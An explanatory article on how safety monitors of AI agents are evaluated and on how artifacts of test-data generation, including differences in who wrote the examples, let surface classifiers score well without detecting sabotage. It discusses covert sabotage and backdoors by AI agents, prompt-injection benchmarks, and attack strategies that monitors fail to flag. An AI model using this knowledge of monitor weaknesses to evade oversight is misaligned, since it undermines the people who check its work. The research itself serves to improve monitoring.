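# How artifacts of data generation let safety monitors score well without detecting misbehaviour

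## How safety monitors are tested and how test data can give the answer away

A safety monitor reads the work of another AI system and scores how likely that work is to contain misbehaviour, such as sabotaged code or a disabled security control. Many monitors are language models with a prompt that describes what to look for. AI companies use monitors to check the work of agents they use internally, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line. Human reviewers then look at the work that the monitors flag.

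The record that a monitor reads is called a transcript, and its contents vary. Anthropic's risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes one monitor that reads only the model's output, including its written reasoning, and another that also reads the prompt. Later filters discard about 95% of what the prompt-reading monitor flags, and researchers review roughly 50 transcripts a week by hand. OpenAI monitors the full record of its agents' runs, including reasoning, for GPT-6 Astra and similar models. In research, the transcript may be a single submitted program. Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, so they read no text.

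Researchers test a monitor on positives (cases labelled as containing misbehaviour) and negatives (cases labelled as free of it), and check whether the positives get higher scores.

### Scoring a monitor

The usual summary number is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a random positive and S⁻ is the score of a random negative. Suppose a monitor gives three positives the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four negatives the scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive at 0.9 scores higher than all four negatives, the one at 0.7 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two and ties with one. Counting the tie as half, the total is 9.5 out of 12 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. A monitor that scored at random would get 0.5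 on average.

AUROC depends only on the ranking, but a company that runs a monitor also has to choose a threshold score above which a person will review the case. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor in the example catches two of the three positives and wrongly flags one of the four negatives, which is a catch rate of 67% at a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false alarm but lowers the catch rate to 33%. Researchers therefore often fix a low false-positive rate in advance and report the catch rate at that level. In *RSI Control* (2026), a test of covert sabotage by agents that work on AI development, monitors that read the transcript reached AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.94 but caught only 56–81% of the successful attacks at a 2% false-positive rate.

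The strictness is necessary because misbehaviour is presumably rare in real use. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors estimated the probability of sabotage after 90 minutes with a transcript, and their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59. Flagging every transcript rated 54% or above caught 51% of the sabotaged transcripts but also flagged 31% of the innocent ones. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised those figures to 82% and 73%. If only 1% of transcripts contained sabotage and the auditors' error rates stayed the same, about 1.6% of the audits flagged at a 50% threshold would involve sabotage.

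### Why developers manufacture the positives

Confirmed cases of real misbehaviour are scarce. OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, and according to IT Brief UK no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. Anthropic widened a search for test runs that had reached the open internet to roughly 481 million transcripts and found four models, according to TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Both counts depend on what the searches could find, so they don't bound the true rate of misbehaviour, but neither company has thousands of confirmed cases to test monitors on.

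Real traffic is also hard to label. If auditors with 90 minutes per transcript can barely tell sabotage from honest work, nobody can build a reliable set of subtle examples of misbehaviour by reading real traffic. But someone who constructs a test case knows, or believes they know, what is in it.

Having records of past incidents would not fully solve this either. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that an evaluation before deployment concerns harms nobody has yet seen from the new agent. Incidents from an older model are at best a stand-in for those harms.

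So developers make their own positive examples, most simply by instructing a model to pursue a harmful goal alongside its ordinary task, then removing that instruction before the monitor reads the transcript. People also write attacks by hand. *Screwtape* (2026) uses a newer method, editing innocent transcripts from real agents into attack transcripts, partly because transcripts from synthetic settings differ from those a monitor processes in production. Developers often don't need to make negative examples, because honest runs and ordinary traffic are plentiful.

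Companies' published figures are based partly on cases of this sort. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic both use synthetic attack transcripts to assess offline monitoring, which takes place after the agent has acted. Griffin and colleagues also list Google DeepMind among the companies whose recent system cards (the safety documents that accompany a model) include tests with manufactured attacks.

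The table shows selected results from Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview. They are for the monitor that reads both prompt and output, in the version in use at the time. SHADE-Arena is a benchmark in which a model attempts a hidden harmful task, and METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

| What the monitor read | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
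| SHADE-Arena attempts, with the model's extended reasoning | 97% |
| Transcripts that people made in an internal exercise | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts, chosen for reckless behaviour or security risk | 5 of 7 |
| Best attack strategy found by a METR staff member | about 0% |
| Ordinary monitored internal traffic | 1% |

The result depends on where the positives came from. The counts of five and seven are too small to support a comparison between real and synthetic cases, and reckless behaviour may also be harder to classify than scheming. But the first and last rows show the general problem. A monitor that flags every synthetic transcript and 1% of real traffic has separated two groups that differ in misbehaviour, authorship, setting and purpose. The two rates alone do not show which of these differences the monitor responded to.

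GovAI's own complaint is about reporting. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. (The Mythos Preview report does include one small test of this, in which Anthropic injected five red-team transcripts into a day's traffic and the filters surfaced four.) OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything its employees had flagged independently, but this gives outsiders little information if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI also asks companies to make synthetic attacks resemble hypothetical real ones, because the catch rates are informative only if they do. The most important requirement here is a separate one, that positives and negatives should differ only in the misbehaviour.

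### What counts as an artifact

In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) write a test case as x = (s, z). The part z is one cue singled out for study, such as the length of the transcript or the presence of a tag. The part s is everything else needed to judge the case: the request, the history, the tool and its arguments. If y is the label, z predicts it whenever P(y | z) differs from P(y). This split does not assume that z is irrelevant, since a cue may predict the label because it is good evidence.

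An artifact is a cue that predicts the label because of how the data were made, not because misbehaviour produces it. To make this exact, let g stand for the generation pipeline behind a case, meaning every step that produced it, from the author and the prompt to the final filtering. Then

P(z | y) = Σ_g P(z | g, y) · P(g | y)

In the pure case, misbehaviour has no effect on the cue once the pipeline is fixed, so P(z | g, y) = P(z | g). Any difference in the cue between positives and negatives must then come from P(g | y), because the two groups went through different pipelines.

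Suppose all the positives come from a pipeline that leaves a certain phrase in 80% of its transcripts, and all the negatives come from one that leaves it in 10%. The rule "flag anything with the phrase" has a catch rate of 80%, a false-positive rate of 10% and an AUROC of 0.85, even though it doesn't check for misbehaviour. If both groups came from the same mixture of pipelines, its AUROC would be 0.5. A rule like this, which uses an artifact in place of the property under test, is called a shortcut. Many real cues correlate with the label partly because of the pipeline and partly because of the behaviour.

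Three other faults are easy to confuse with artifacts, and a test set can have all of them at once.

Artifacts differ from wrong labels because an artifact is a pattern across cases that may each be labelled correctly. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026) studies a public set of backdoored programs, which pass the ordinary tests but give a wrong answer on a trigger input that the attacker chose. Of the 172 backdoored programs in the standard test set, 17 go wrong only on an input that the problem forbids (for instance M > N when the problem requires M ≤ N). These are hard cases because the programs' author did try to plant a flaw, but any output is acceptable on a forbidden input, so Debsarkar and Nahata do not count the backdoors as real. Another seven programs fail a public test. Removing all 24 barely changed the score of a classifier that only counts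 words, which went from 0.806 to 0.817, so the giveaway was still in the data.

A test set is unrealistic if its transcripts differ from those in deployment, and it contains an artifact if something other than the misbehaviour itself distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones. The phrase "side task" can cause both problems. Instructions to misbehave often describe a "main task" and a "side task", and Griffin and colleagues found that a model given such an instruction tends to repeat "side task" in its reasoning. They remove the instruction before the monitor reads the transcript, but the phrase remains in the reasoning. This makes the transcript unrealistic, because no ordinary user asked for a side task, and the phrase is also an artifact if only the positives contain it. A developer could add harmless side tasks to the negatives so that the phrase no longer predicts the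 label, but the transcripts would be just as unrealistic. A test set can also be realistic and still contain an artifact. For example, if the positives were all genuine incidents from one coding tool and the negatives were all genuine innocent work from another, a monitor could easily separate them by recognising the tool.

Some cues come from the misbehaviour itself. A backdoor usually needs a condition that recognises its trigger, and the words most indicative of backdoors in Debsarkar and Nahata's classifier were "and", "==" and "if", which any added special case would contain. These words are valid but weak evidence, because honest programs also contain many conditions. The classifier also associated human idioms such as "for i" with honest programs. That cue is an artifact, because people had written the honest programs and language models the backdoored ones.

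In a harder case, Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined 1,220 agent steps derived from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads. Its attack templates wrap the planted text in a tag named INFORMATION, which appears in the history of all 352 unsafe steps and 321 of the 868 safe ones. A good monitor should take the presence of untrusted outside text into account because it is relevant to the risk, but the tag's spelling is an accident of the template. Since the same string indicates both, its correlation with the label cannot show which one a monitor responds to. Finding out requires a test of reliance, in which researchers change only the cue and see whether the monitor's decision changes.

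### The precedent in language inference

Researchers in natural language processing met the same problem years before anyone built safety monitors for AI agents. In language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For each premise in SNLI, a large Stanford dataset, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Nobody should be able to tell the label from the hypothesis alone.

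Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that never saw the premise. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that helped reveal the label. They often added a negation to contradict a premise, and replaced specific words with general ones ("animal" for "dog") to write something entailed. Hypotheses in the "neither" class also tended to be longer. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the problem is the distribution of the data, and that these patterns do not make any single item incorrect.

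They then retested three strong systems on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The best system's accuracy fell sharply, from 86.5% on the full test set to 72.7%. That is still far above guessing, so the artifacts alone did not explain the systems' accuracy.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) found this fault in six of ten datasets, where a classifier given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest where people had written the hypotheses specifically for the dataset, as in SNLI.

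Datasets written by language models instead of crowd workers also contain giveaway words. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b the original instructions for SNLI and trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the results. The classifiers were 86% to 96% accurate, compared with 72% for the same type of classifier on the human-written items. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. The two researchers agreed with 94.3% of a sample of GPT-4's labels, so data with an artifact this strong could still pass an ordinary quality check. Many of the giveaway words came directly from the prompt.

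Poliak and colleagues recommended that dataset reports include the score of a hypothesis-only classifier. The counterpart for monitors is a surface baseline, a simple classifier that uses only cues such as word counts or length. Its score is the floor against which to judge monitors' scores on the same test set.

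## Measuring how much of a score needs no detection at all

A surface baseline can score well only if the positives and negatives in a test set differ in a feature it can measure. How much the two groups differ overall also limits how well any monitor can score on them.

### The highest score a test set allows

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of positives that a monitor flags and the share of negatives that it passes. A monitor that ignores the transcript gets 0.5. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies a classical statistical bound to monitors that read a single transcript:

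balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

Here P₀ is the distribution of the negatives and P₁ is the distribution of the positives. TV is the total-variation distance, the largest gap between P₁(B) and P₀(B) over all sets B of transcripts. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no transcript could come from both.

To prove the bound, let A be the set of transcripts that the monitor flags. It flags a share P₁(A) of the positives and passes a share 1 − P₀(A) of the negatives, so

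balanced accuracy = ½ [P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₁(A) − P₀(A)]

The last bracket cannot exceed TV(P₀, P₁), the largest such gap for any set. A monitor that decides partly at random does no better, because its balanced accuracy is an average of the balanced accuracies of deterministic monitors. To reach the bound, a monitor has to flag exactly the transcripts that are more common among positives than among negatives.

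That ideal rule uses every difference between the groups, whatever caused it, so an artifact alone can produce the distance. If a phrase appears in a share p₁ of the positives and a share p₀ of the negatives, the transcripts that contain it form one of the sets B, so TV(P₀, P₁) is at least |p₁ − p₀|.

Suppose the phrase appears in 80 of 100 positives and 30 of 100 negatives. Flagging every transcript with the phrase catches 80% of the positives and passes 70% of the negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. The AUROC is also 0.75. Of the 10,000 positive-negative pairs, 80 × 70 = 5,600 have the phrase only in the positive, and 80 × 30 + 20 × 70 = 3,800 have it in both or neither. These ties count half, which gives (5,600 + 1,900) / 10,000 = 0.75. If the groups differ in nothing else, TV is 0.5 and no monitor can exceed a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

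AUROC has a higher ceiling because a score with many values can rank cases more finely than a yes-or-no rule. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives this ceiling for detectors of machine-written text, and the review *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives it as ½ + TV − ½TV². When TV is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.875, so an AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV above 0.5, as the 2023 paper points out. A test set reaches the 0.875 ceiling if half the positives contain a phrase that no negative has, half the negatives contain another phrase that no positive has, and the remaining cases are indistinguishable.

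TV can't be computed directly for real transcripts because there are too many possible ones, but the score of a surface baseline gives a minimum for it. Rearranging the AUROC formula gives TV ≥ 1 − √(2 − 2 × AUROC). The word-count classifier that Debsarkar and Nahata ran on backdoored programs had an AUROC of 0.806, so word frequencies alone imply a TV of at least about 0.38 between the two groups, subject to sampling error.

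### Measuring a floor

The first decision is which inputs to give the baseline. Debsarkar and Nahata's word-count classifier is a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs, weighted by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in most programs. They also fitted a classifier that uses none of the code, only the problem's difficulty, its number of test cases and the length of its statement. A length baseline needs no fitting, because the character count can serve as the score. The baseline should get the same version of each case as the monitors, because small differences can change its score. For example, the word-count classifier would have scored 0.891 if comments had been left in the programs.

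The classifier must then score cases that it did not train on, because with thousands of words available, some combination will always happen to occur in only one of the groups. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) took this precaution in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data, and their blind baselines attempt this without consulting the model. Das et al. trained word-count classifiers on 80% of the texts, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated the procedure over ten splits.

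If several cases come from the same task, a classifier can score well on a random split by memorising words peculiar to that task. On a dataset of book excerpts, Das and colleagues got an AUROC of 91.4%, but only 80.3% when no author appeared in both the training and the test texts. Some of the original score presumably came from details such as characters' names. For the same reason, Debsarkar and Nahata divide their rebuilt data into five folds by problem, keeping all programs for one problem together. They train on four folds, score the fifth, rotate until every program has a score, and compute one AUROC over all the programs.

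Researchers can also hold out a whole domain, such as banking, instead of a single task. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that memorises, for each tool an agent can call, whether most calls to it in the training data were unsafe. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of flags that are correct. When they split the data with the sole constraint that steps from the same interaction stayed together, F1 was 0.901. It fell to 0.495 when they held out a whole domain, because only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also occurs in another domain. The higher figure is the relevant baseline for a monitor trained on a random part of the benchmark. The lower figure shows that the table would be of little use in a new domain.

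The researcher next checks the score against chance by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the training, many times. In 95% of Debsarkar and Nahata's 1,000 shuffles, the word-count classifier scored below 0.541, so 0.806 is far above what chance produces on a test set of this size, while a floor of 0.53 would have been indistinguishable from chance. The check matters even more when a cue may point either way and researchers report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, because a useless cue then scores above 0.5 on average.

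A bootstrap measures how precise the floor is. The researcher draws tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this many times. Debsarkar and Nahata repeated it 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results for their word-count classifier ran from 0.771 to 0.841. The researcher draws whole tasks rather than individual cases because cases from one task resemble each other, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. To compare a floor with a monitor, the researcher scores both on the same draws.

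Finally, the floor should also be computed by comparing cases only within the same task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that fail without reporting an error. Transcript length alone detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.640 overall. But the AUROC was 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing runs were longer, and 0.456 on retail tasks, where they were slightly shorter, so the overall figure describes neither domain well.

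Pooling can also have the opposite effect, making a cue look informative about the cases when it only identifies the task. On the full set of backdoored programs, Debsarkar and Nahata got an AUROC of 0.892 from facts about the problem. The AUROC was exactly 0.5 when they compared only programs written for the same problem, because those programs share the same facts. The pooled figure is the right comparison for a monitor whose own AUROC pools all tasks, while the within-task figure isolates differences between the cases themselves.

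Even a carefully built baseline gives only a lower bound on the score that needs no detection, so a low baseline score doesn't show that a test set is free of artifacts. A better baseline might score higher. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text scored 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A baseline can also miss an artifact entirely. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) planted an artifact in a language-inference dataset by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. Only the combination of the two words revealed the label. A classifier that saw just one of the sentences could learn nothing from its code word, but one that saw both could get every item right.

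### The advantage that survives a repair

If researchers suspect an artifact, they can rebuild the test set without it and measure the floor again. Debsarkar and Nahata summarise the change as the share of the baseline's advantage over chance that remains:

ρ = (rebuilt AUROC − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

Suppose a word-count classifier has an AUROC of 0.90 on the original cases and 0.70 on the rebuilt ones. Then ρ = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, so half of its advantage over chance remains. Dividing one AUROC by the other would give 0.78 and understate the improvement, because even a useless classifier gets 0.5. A ρ of 0 means the baseline can no longer separate the groups. A ρ above 1 means the rebuilt cases are easier to separate than the originals, which can happen if the repair introduces a new artifact.

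The two AUROCs should come from the same tasks, with the classifier fitted separately on each version. A classifier fitted on fewer problems performs worse. On random subsets of Debsarkar and Nahata's original pairs, the word-count AUROC averaged 0.851 with 623 problems and 0.773 with 99. Comparing a small rebuilt set with a large original one would therefore seem to show an improvement even if the repair had no effect.

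ρ becomes unstable when the original floor is low. If the original AUROC is 0.90, an error of 0.02 in the rebuilt AUROC moves ρ by 0.05. If the original is 0.56, the same error moves it by a third. Small samples cause trouble too, and for one comparison on 99 problems the 95% interval for ρ ran from 0.66 to 1.09, which is compatible with removing a third of the advantage or none of it.

The value also depends on which baseline is used. On one rebuilt set, Debsarkar and Nahata got 0.39 with a classifier that counts words and 0.49 with one that counts short strings of characters. Any remaining advantage may not be an artifact, since words such as "if" are partly evidence of the backdoor itself.

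### Why subtracting the floor goes wrong

If a monitor scores 0.85 and the floor is 0.80, that does not necessarily mean that only 0.05 of the monitor's score reflects detection. Naagarajan and Streif use a similar subtraction for a related task, naming the step at which a failed run went wrong. On their data, a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. They choose the best of three such positional rules on a random half of the runs, measure its accuracy on the other half, and subtract that accuracy from each method's. They credit a method only if the difference is reliably positive.

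Subtracting the accuracy of guessing by position alone keeps readers from being impressed by 80% accuracy when the last step is the answer 80% of the time. A positive difference shows that the method does more than guess by position, though it might still rely on some other artifact, such as wording. The absence of a gain, however, does not show that the method detects nothing.

A monitor might find the actual flaw in 40 of 100 backdoored programs, give those 40 a high score, and give every other program the same low score. Its AUROC would be 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.70. If a phrase appears in 80% of the backdoored programs and 20% of the honest ones in the same test set, scoring programs by that phrase alone gives a floor of 0.80. Subtracting the floor from the monitor's AUROC gives a contribution of −0.10, even though every program the monitor flagged was sabotaged and it flagged each one for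 the right reason.

Real data show the same pattern. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, point out that the difference between two methods' accuracies equals gains minus losses, where gains are the share of cases that only the first method gets right and losses are the share that only the second does. On 168 runs of a video-analysis agent, the language model GPT-4.1 was 7.1 percentage points less accurate at naming the faulty step than a rule that always picks the last one. GPT-4.1 correctly named 27 of the 45 faulty steps that the rule missed, but it was less accurate overall because it missed 39 others that the rule got right.

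They also compared GPT-4.1 with a word-count classifier that sees only one turn of the run at a time and therefore cannot check a claim against earlier events. On 163 failed runs, each was right 82 times:

| | GPT-4.1 right | GPT-4.1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 36 | 46 |
| Classifier wrong | 46 | 35 |

The classifier and GPT-4.1 were equally accurate, but they often succeeded on different runs. Both succeeded on 36 runs, compared with about 41 expected if their successes had been unrelated. The tie also depends on the mix of cases. The classifier scored 65.7% to GPT-4.1's 48.1% on errors that the dataset's builders had injected, but 20.0% to 54.5% on errors that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 would have scored higher overall on a benchmark with a larger share of natural errors.

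Debsarkar and Nahata found a similar result for monitors of misbehaviour. On pairs of programs that one model had written, the judgements of their word-count classifier and a Claude Sonnet 5 monitor were almost unrelated from pair to pair, with a correlation of 0.04. The monitor was therefore responding mostly to something other than what the classifier had picked up.

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can also mislead. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the truth, with word-count classifiers trained on the responses. For Gemma, the classifiers scored 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. The paper suggests that the Gemma probe may rely partly on surface features, which seems right. For Llama, the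 gap was 0.03 to 0.08, and the paper concludes that Llama's activations hold some information beyond the text. That does not follow, because word counts capture only part of what a text contains, and a stronger classifier given the same responses might have closed the gap.

A high floor shows that the score alone cannot serve as evidence of detection. Das and colleagues go further, concluding that the existing evaluations "tell us nothing about membership leakage". Their blind baselines beat the best published attacks on all eight datasets they studied, and on one of them caught 94.7% of the training texts at a 5% false-positive rate, against 43.2% for the best attack. Their conclusion is fair as a judgement of the evaluations, because a blind baseline should score at chance if the test is sound, but it does not show that the attacks extract nothing from the model.

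*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested whether a language model trained on SNLI, a language inference dataset, ignored the premise. A version that saw only the hypothesis was 70% accurate, compared with 91% for the full model. Srikanth and Rudinger took items that a simple classifier had got right, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the premise would have failed nearly all of the rewritten items. The full model got 76% to 90% right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when the label changed from "neither" to "entails". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found more mixed results, with some models still relying on the partial input. Both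 papers' results fit Srikanth and Rudinger's description of a strong partial-input baseline as an "agnostic warning sign".

Comparing a monitor's scores among cases with similar values of the cue is more informative than subtraction. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this with 270 runs from LinuxArena, a collection of agent runs on live software. Command length separated attacks from honest work in these runs with an AUROC of 0.905. Within four bands of similar length, the AUROC for length dropped to 0.607 but the monitor's was still 0.896, so the monitor was not just ranking runs by length.

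A second method is to fit a line that predicts the monitor's score from length and keep only the residual. This lowered the AUROC of Naagarajan and Streif's activation-based detector from 0.787 to 0.679. Such corrections can remove real evidence of failure, since an agent may take longer because it is failing, and they cover only the cue that somebody thought to measure. They also don't show that the monitor relies on the cue, which in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's three levels of inference requires editing the cue itself.

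### Trained baselines and prompted monitors

Debsarkar and Nahata's word-count classifier outranked 20 of 24 published monitors, but it was trained on 1,209 labelled pairs of programs from the benchmark's training set, while the monitors were language models given only a prompt. A defender of the monitors can fairly object that such an unequal comparison is weak evidence about their ability to detect sabotage.

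Xu's experiments make the objection more precise. He had nine language models judge whether an assistant stating a customer's personal details in a short exchange had leaked another customer's data. In one version, every leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. TV was 1, and a 20-line program that checked whether the value suited the field got everything right, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%, so the models had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it.

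In another version each leaked value was an ordinary one for its field, and leaks were recognisable only because Xu's sampling program had designated that value for them. TV was again 1, but the models scored 49.8%. No amount of general knowledge about addresses reveals which address a sampling program prefers, whereas a classifier trained on labelled examples could simply learn it. Xu therefore splits a monitor's shortfall into a part that no monitor could avoid, a part due to missing knowledge and a part due to knowledge it failed to use. (As the bound requires, the models were also at chance in a version that he had built to have a TV of exactly zero.)

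Many artifacts resemble the second version. A prompted monitor has no reason to treat "for i" as a sign of honesty, so scoring below a classifier that has learned to do so should not count against it. A prompted monitor is not fully protected from artifacts, though, because a language model may have learned from its general training what machine-written code looks like.

The comparison still shows that the labels can be predicted without looking for sabotage, however the baseline got its knowledge. So matching the classifier's score does not show that a monitor detects sabotage. The result is also a direct warning about any monitor that learns from the benchmark's labels. Debsarkar and Nahata extend this warning to automated searches that optimise the benchmark score, which would include a search for a better prompt.

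Xu and Gao compared fine-tuned and prompted models at finding errors injected into a text-game agent's runs. The software that injected the errors left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so a model could find that step by looking for where the reasoning ended. Models fine-tuned on the labels identified the right step in at least 99.7% of runs, about 41 points above a prompted GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while the prompted models' accuracy fell by at most 9.

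The comparison is fairer when the baseline and the probe are trained on the same labels. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained its probes and a word-frequency classifier on one synthetic dataset and tested both on separate evaluation sets, where the classifier did significantly worse. Word frequencies learned from the synthetic data therefore do not account for the probes' results. The evaluation sets could still contain artifacts of their own, which the classifier could not learn because it was not trained on those sets. Finding them would require a baseline trained on part of the evaluation sets.

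## Positives and negatives written by different authors

If people write all the negatives in a test set and a language model writes all the positives, anyone who can tell who wrote a case also knows its label. The same is true if one model writes the negatives and another writes the positives. A classifier that recognises each author's work 95% of the time then has a balanced accuracy of 0.95 as a monitor, even though it has learned nothing about misbehaviour.

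Often the overlap between authorship and label is only partial. Suppose one model writes a share a of the positives and a smaller share b of the negatives, and other authors write the rest. Authorship then works like the giveaway phrases in the earlier examples, and flagging everything by that model gives

AUROC = ½ + ½ (a − b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the AUROC is 0.80. It is 0.5 only if a = b. A test set can therefore have several authors without this problem, as long as each writes the same share of the positives as of the negatives.

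This matters only if software can recognise authors, and it can do so very well.

### How accurately classifiers identify an author

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each to identify the source. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of the remaining responses, compared with 20% for guessing. With only two models to choose between, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%. For GPT-4o and Claude it was 99.3%, which by the bound on balanced accuracy implies a total-variation distance of at least 0.986. If one of these two models wrote the positives and the other the negatives, a monitor could get a nearly perfect score even if the two models behaved identically.

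Much of the difference is in ordinary vocabulary. A word-count classifier like Debsarkar and Nahata's identified the correct model out of five 85.5% of the time. GPT-4o tends to use "certainly" and "such as", while Claude tends to use "according to" and "based on" and uses "the" and "and" much less than the others. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of every response, a classifier was still 88.9% accurate. With only the formatting left, such as headings and bullet points, accuracy was 73.1%.

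These habits are hard to remove. Asking four smaller models for plain text lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 91.4%, and asking them for at most 100 words lowered it to 93.0%. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased all the responses from the five chat models, a classifier trained on the paraphrases was still 91.4% accurate. So having a third model reword the positives and negatives in a test set would probably not hide who wrote them. Summarising the responses lowered accuracy to 58.1%, but a summary of a transcript may also leave out the misbehaviour.

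Accuracy was much lower when the responses came from the same model or closely related ones. A classifier identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written a response only 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. For responses from one model with two different sampling settings, accuracy was at most 59.6%, against 50% for guessing. But further training can change a model's style recognisably. The classifier distinguished the base version of a Qwen2.5 model from its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time. This is a concern for tests in which the positives come from a model that researchers trained to misbehave and the negatives come from the original model, although a short round of training may change the style much less than instruction tuning does.

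Classifiers can also tell who wrote a program. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) had eight models write 32,000 C programs. Their classifier distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.56% accuracy and identified which of five leading models wrote a program with 95.40% accuracy. All the tasks came from 300 templates, so the test programs probably resembled the training programs closely, and accuracy on unfamiliar tasks may be lower. Bisztray and colleagues also review earlier detectors that separate human code from machine code. One was 96% accurate on ChatGPT's programs in C and Python, and another was 84.1% accurate on StarCoder2's programs in ten languages. Useful features for such classifiers include variable name length, indentation, brace placement and comment frequency.

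Coding agents leave still more evidence, because they also write messages and choose which actions to take. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from five agents. A classifier with 41 features identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%. *AgenTag* (2026) added 6,618 pull requests under human names. It found that the agents' descriptions of their changes identified them almost as well as all the evidence together, and that the code added little. A monitor that reads an agent's messages may therefore have more clues to authorship than one that reads only the code. *AgenTag* also found signs that datasets labelled as human contain work by AI agents, so a benchmark's builders can be wrong about who wrote their negatives.

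Even the order of actions can be enough to identify which agent produced them. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared ten agents fixing software issues and named the right one from its sequence of actions 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% for a random baseline. Part of the difference between agents comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and procedure. Two scaffolds with fixed procedures were almost perfectly recognisable, whereas GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which ran in the same scaffold, were easy to confuse with each other.

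People who read through a test set may not notice that its positives and negatives have different authors. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants judged news articles written by people and by six language models, and could not reliably tell the two apart. Programmers might do better with code, but a classifier can still easily pick up authorship cues in cases that look uniform to a human reader.

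### Honest programs by people, backdoored programs by models

In the public dataset that Debsarkar and Nahata studied, competitive programmers wrote the honest solutions. Eight language models released by early 2025 wrote most of the backdoored ones, and the rest come from a source that the dataset does not identify. On the standard test set, the 24 published monitors had a median AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.806 for the word-count classifier. Four of the monitors beat the classifier, and all four have at least 24 billion parameters.

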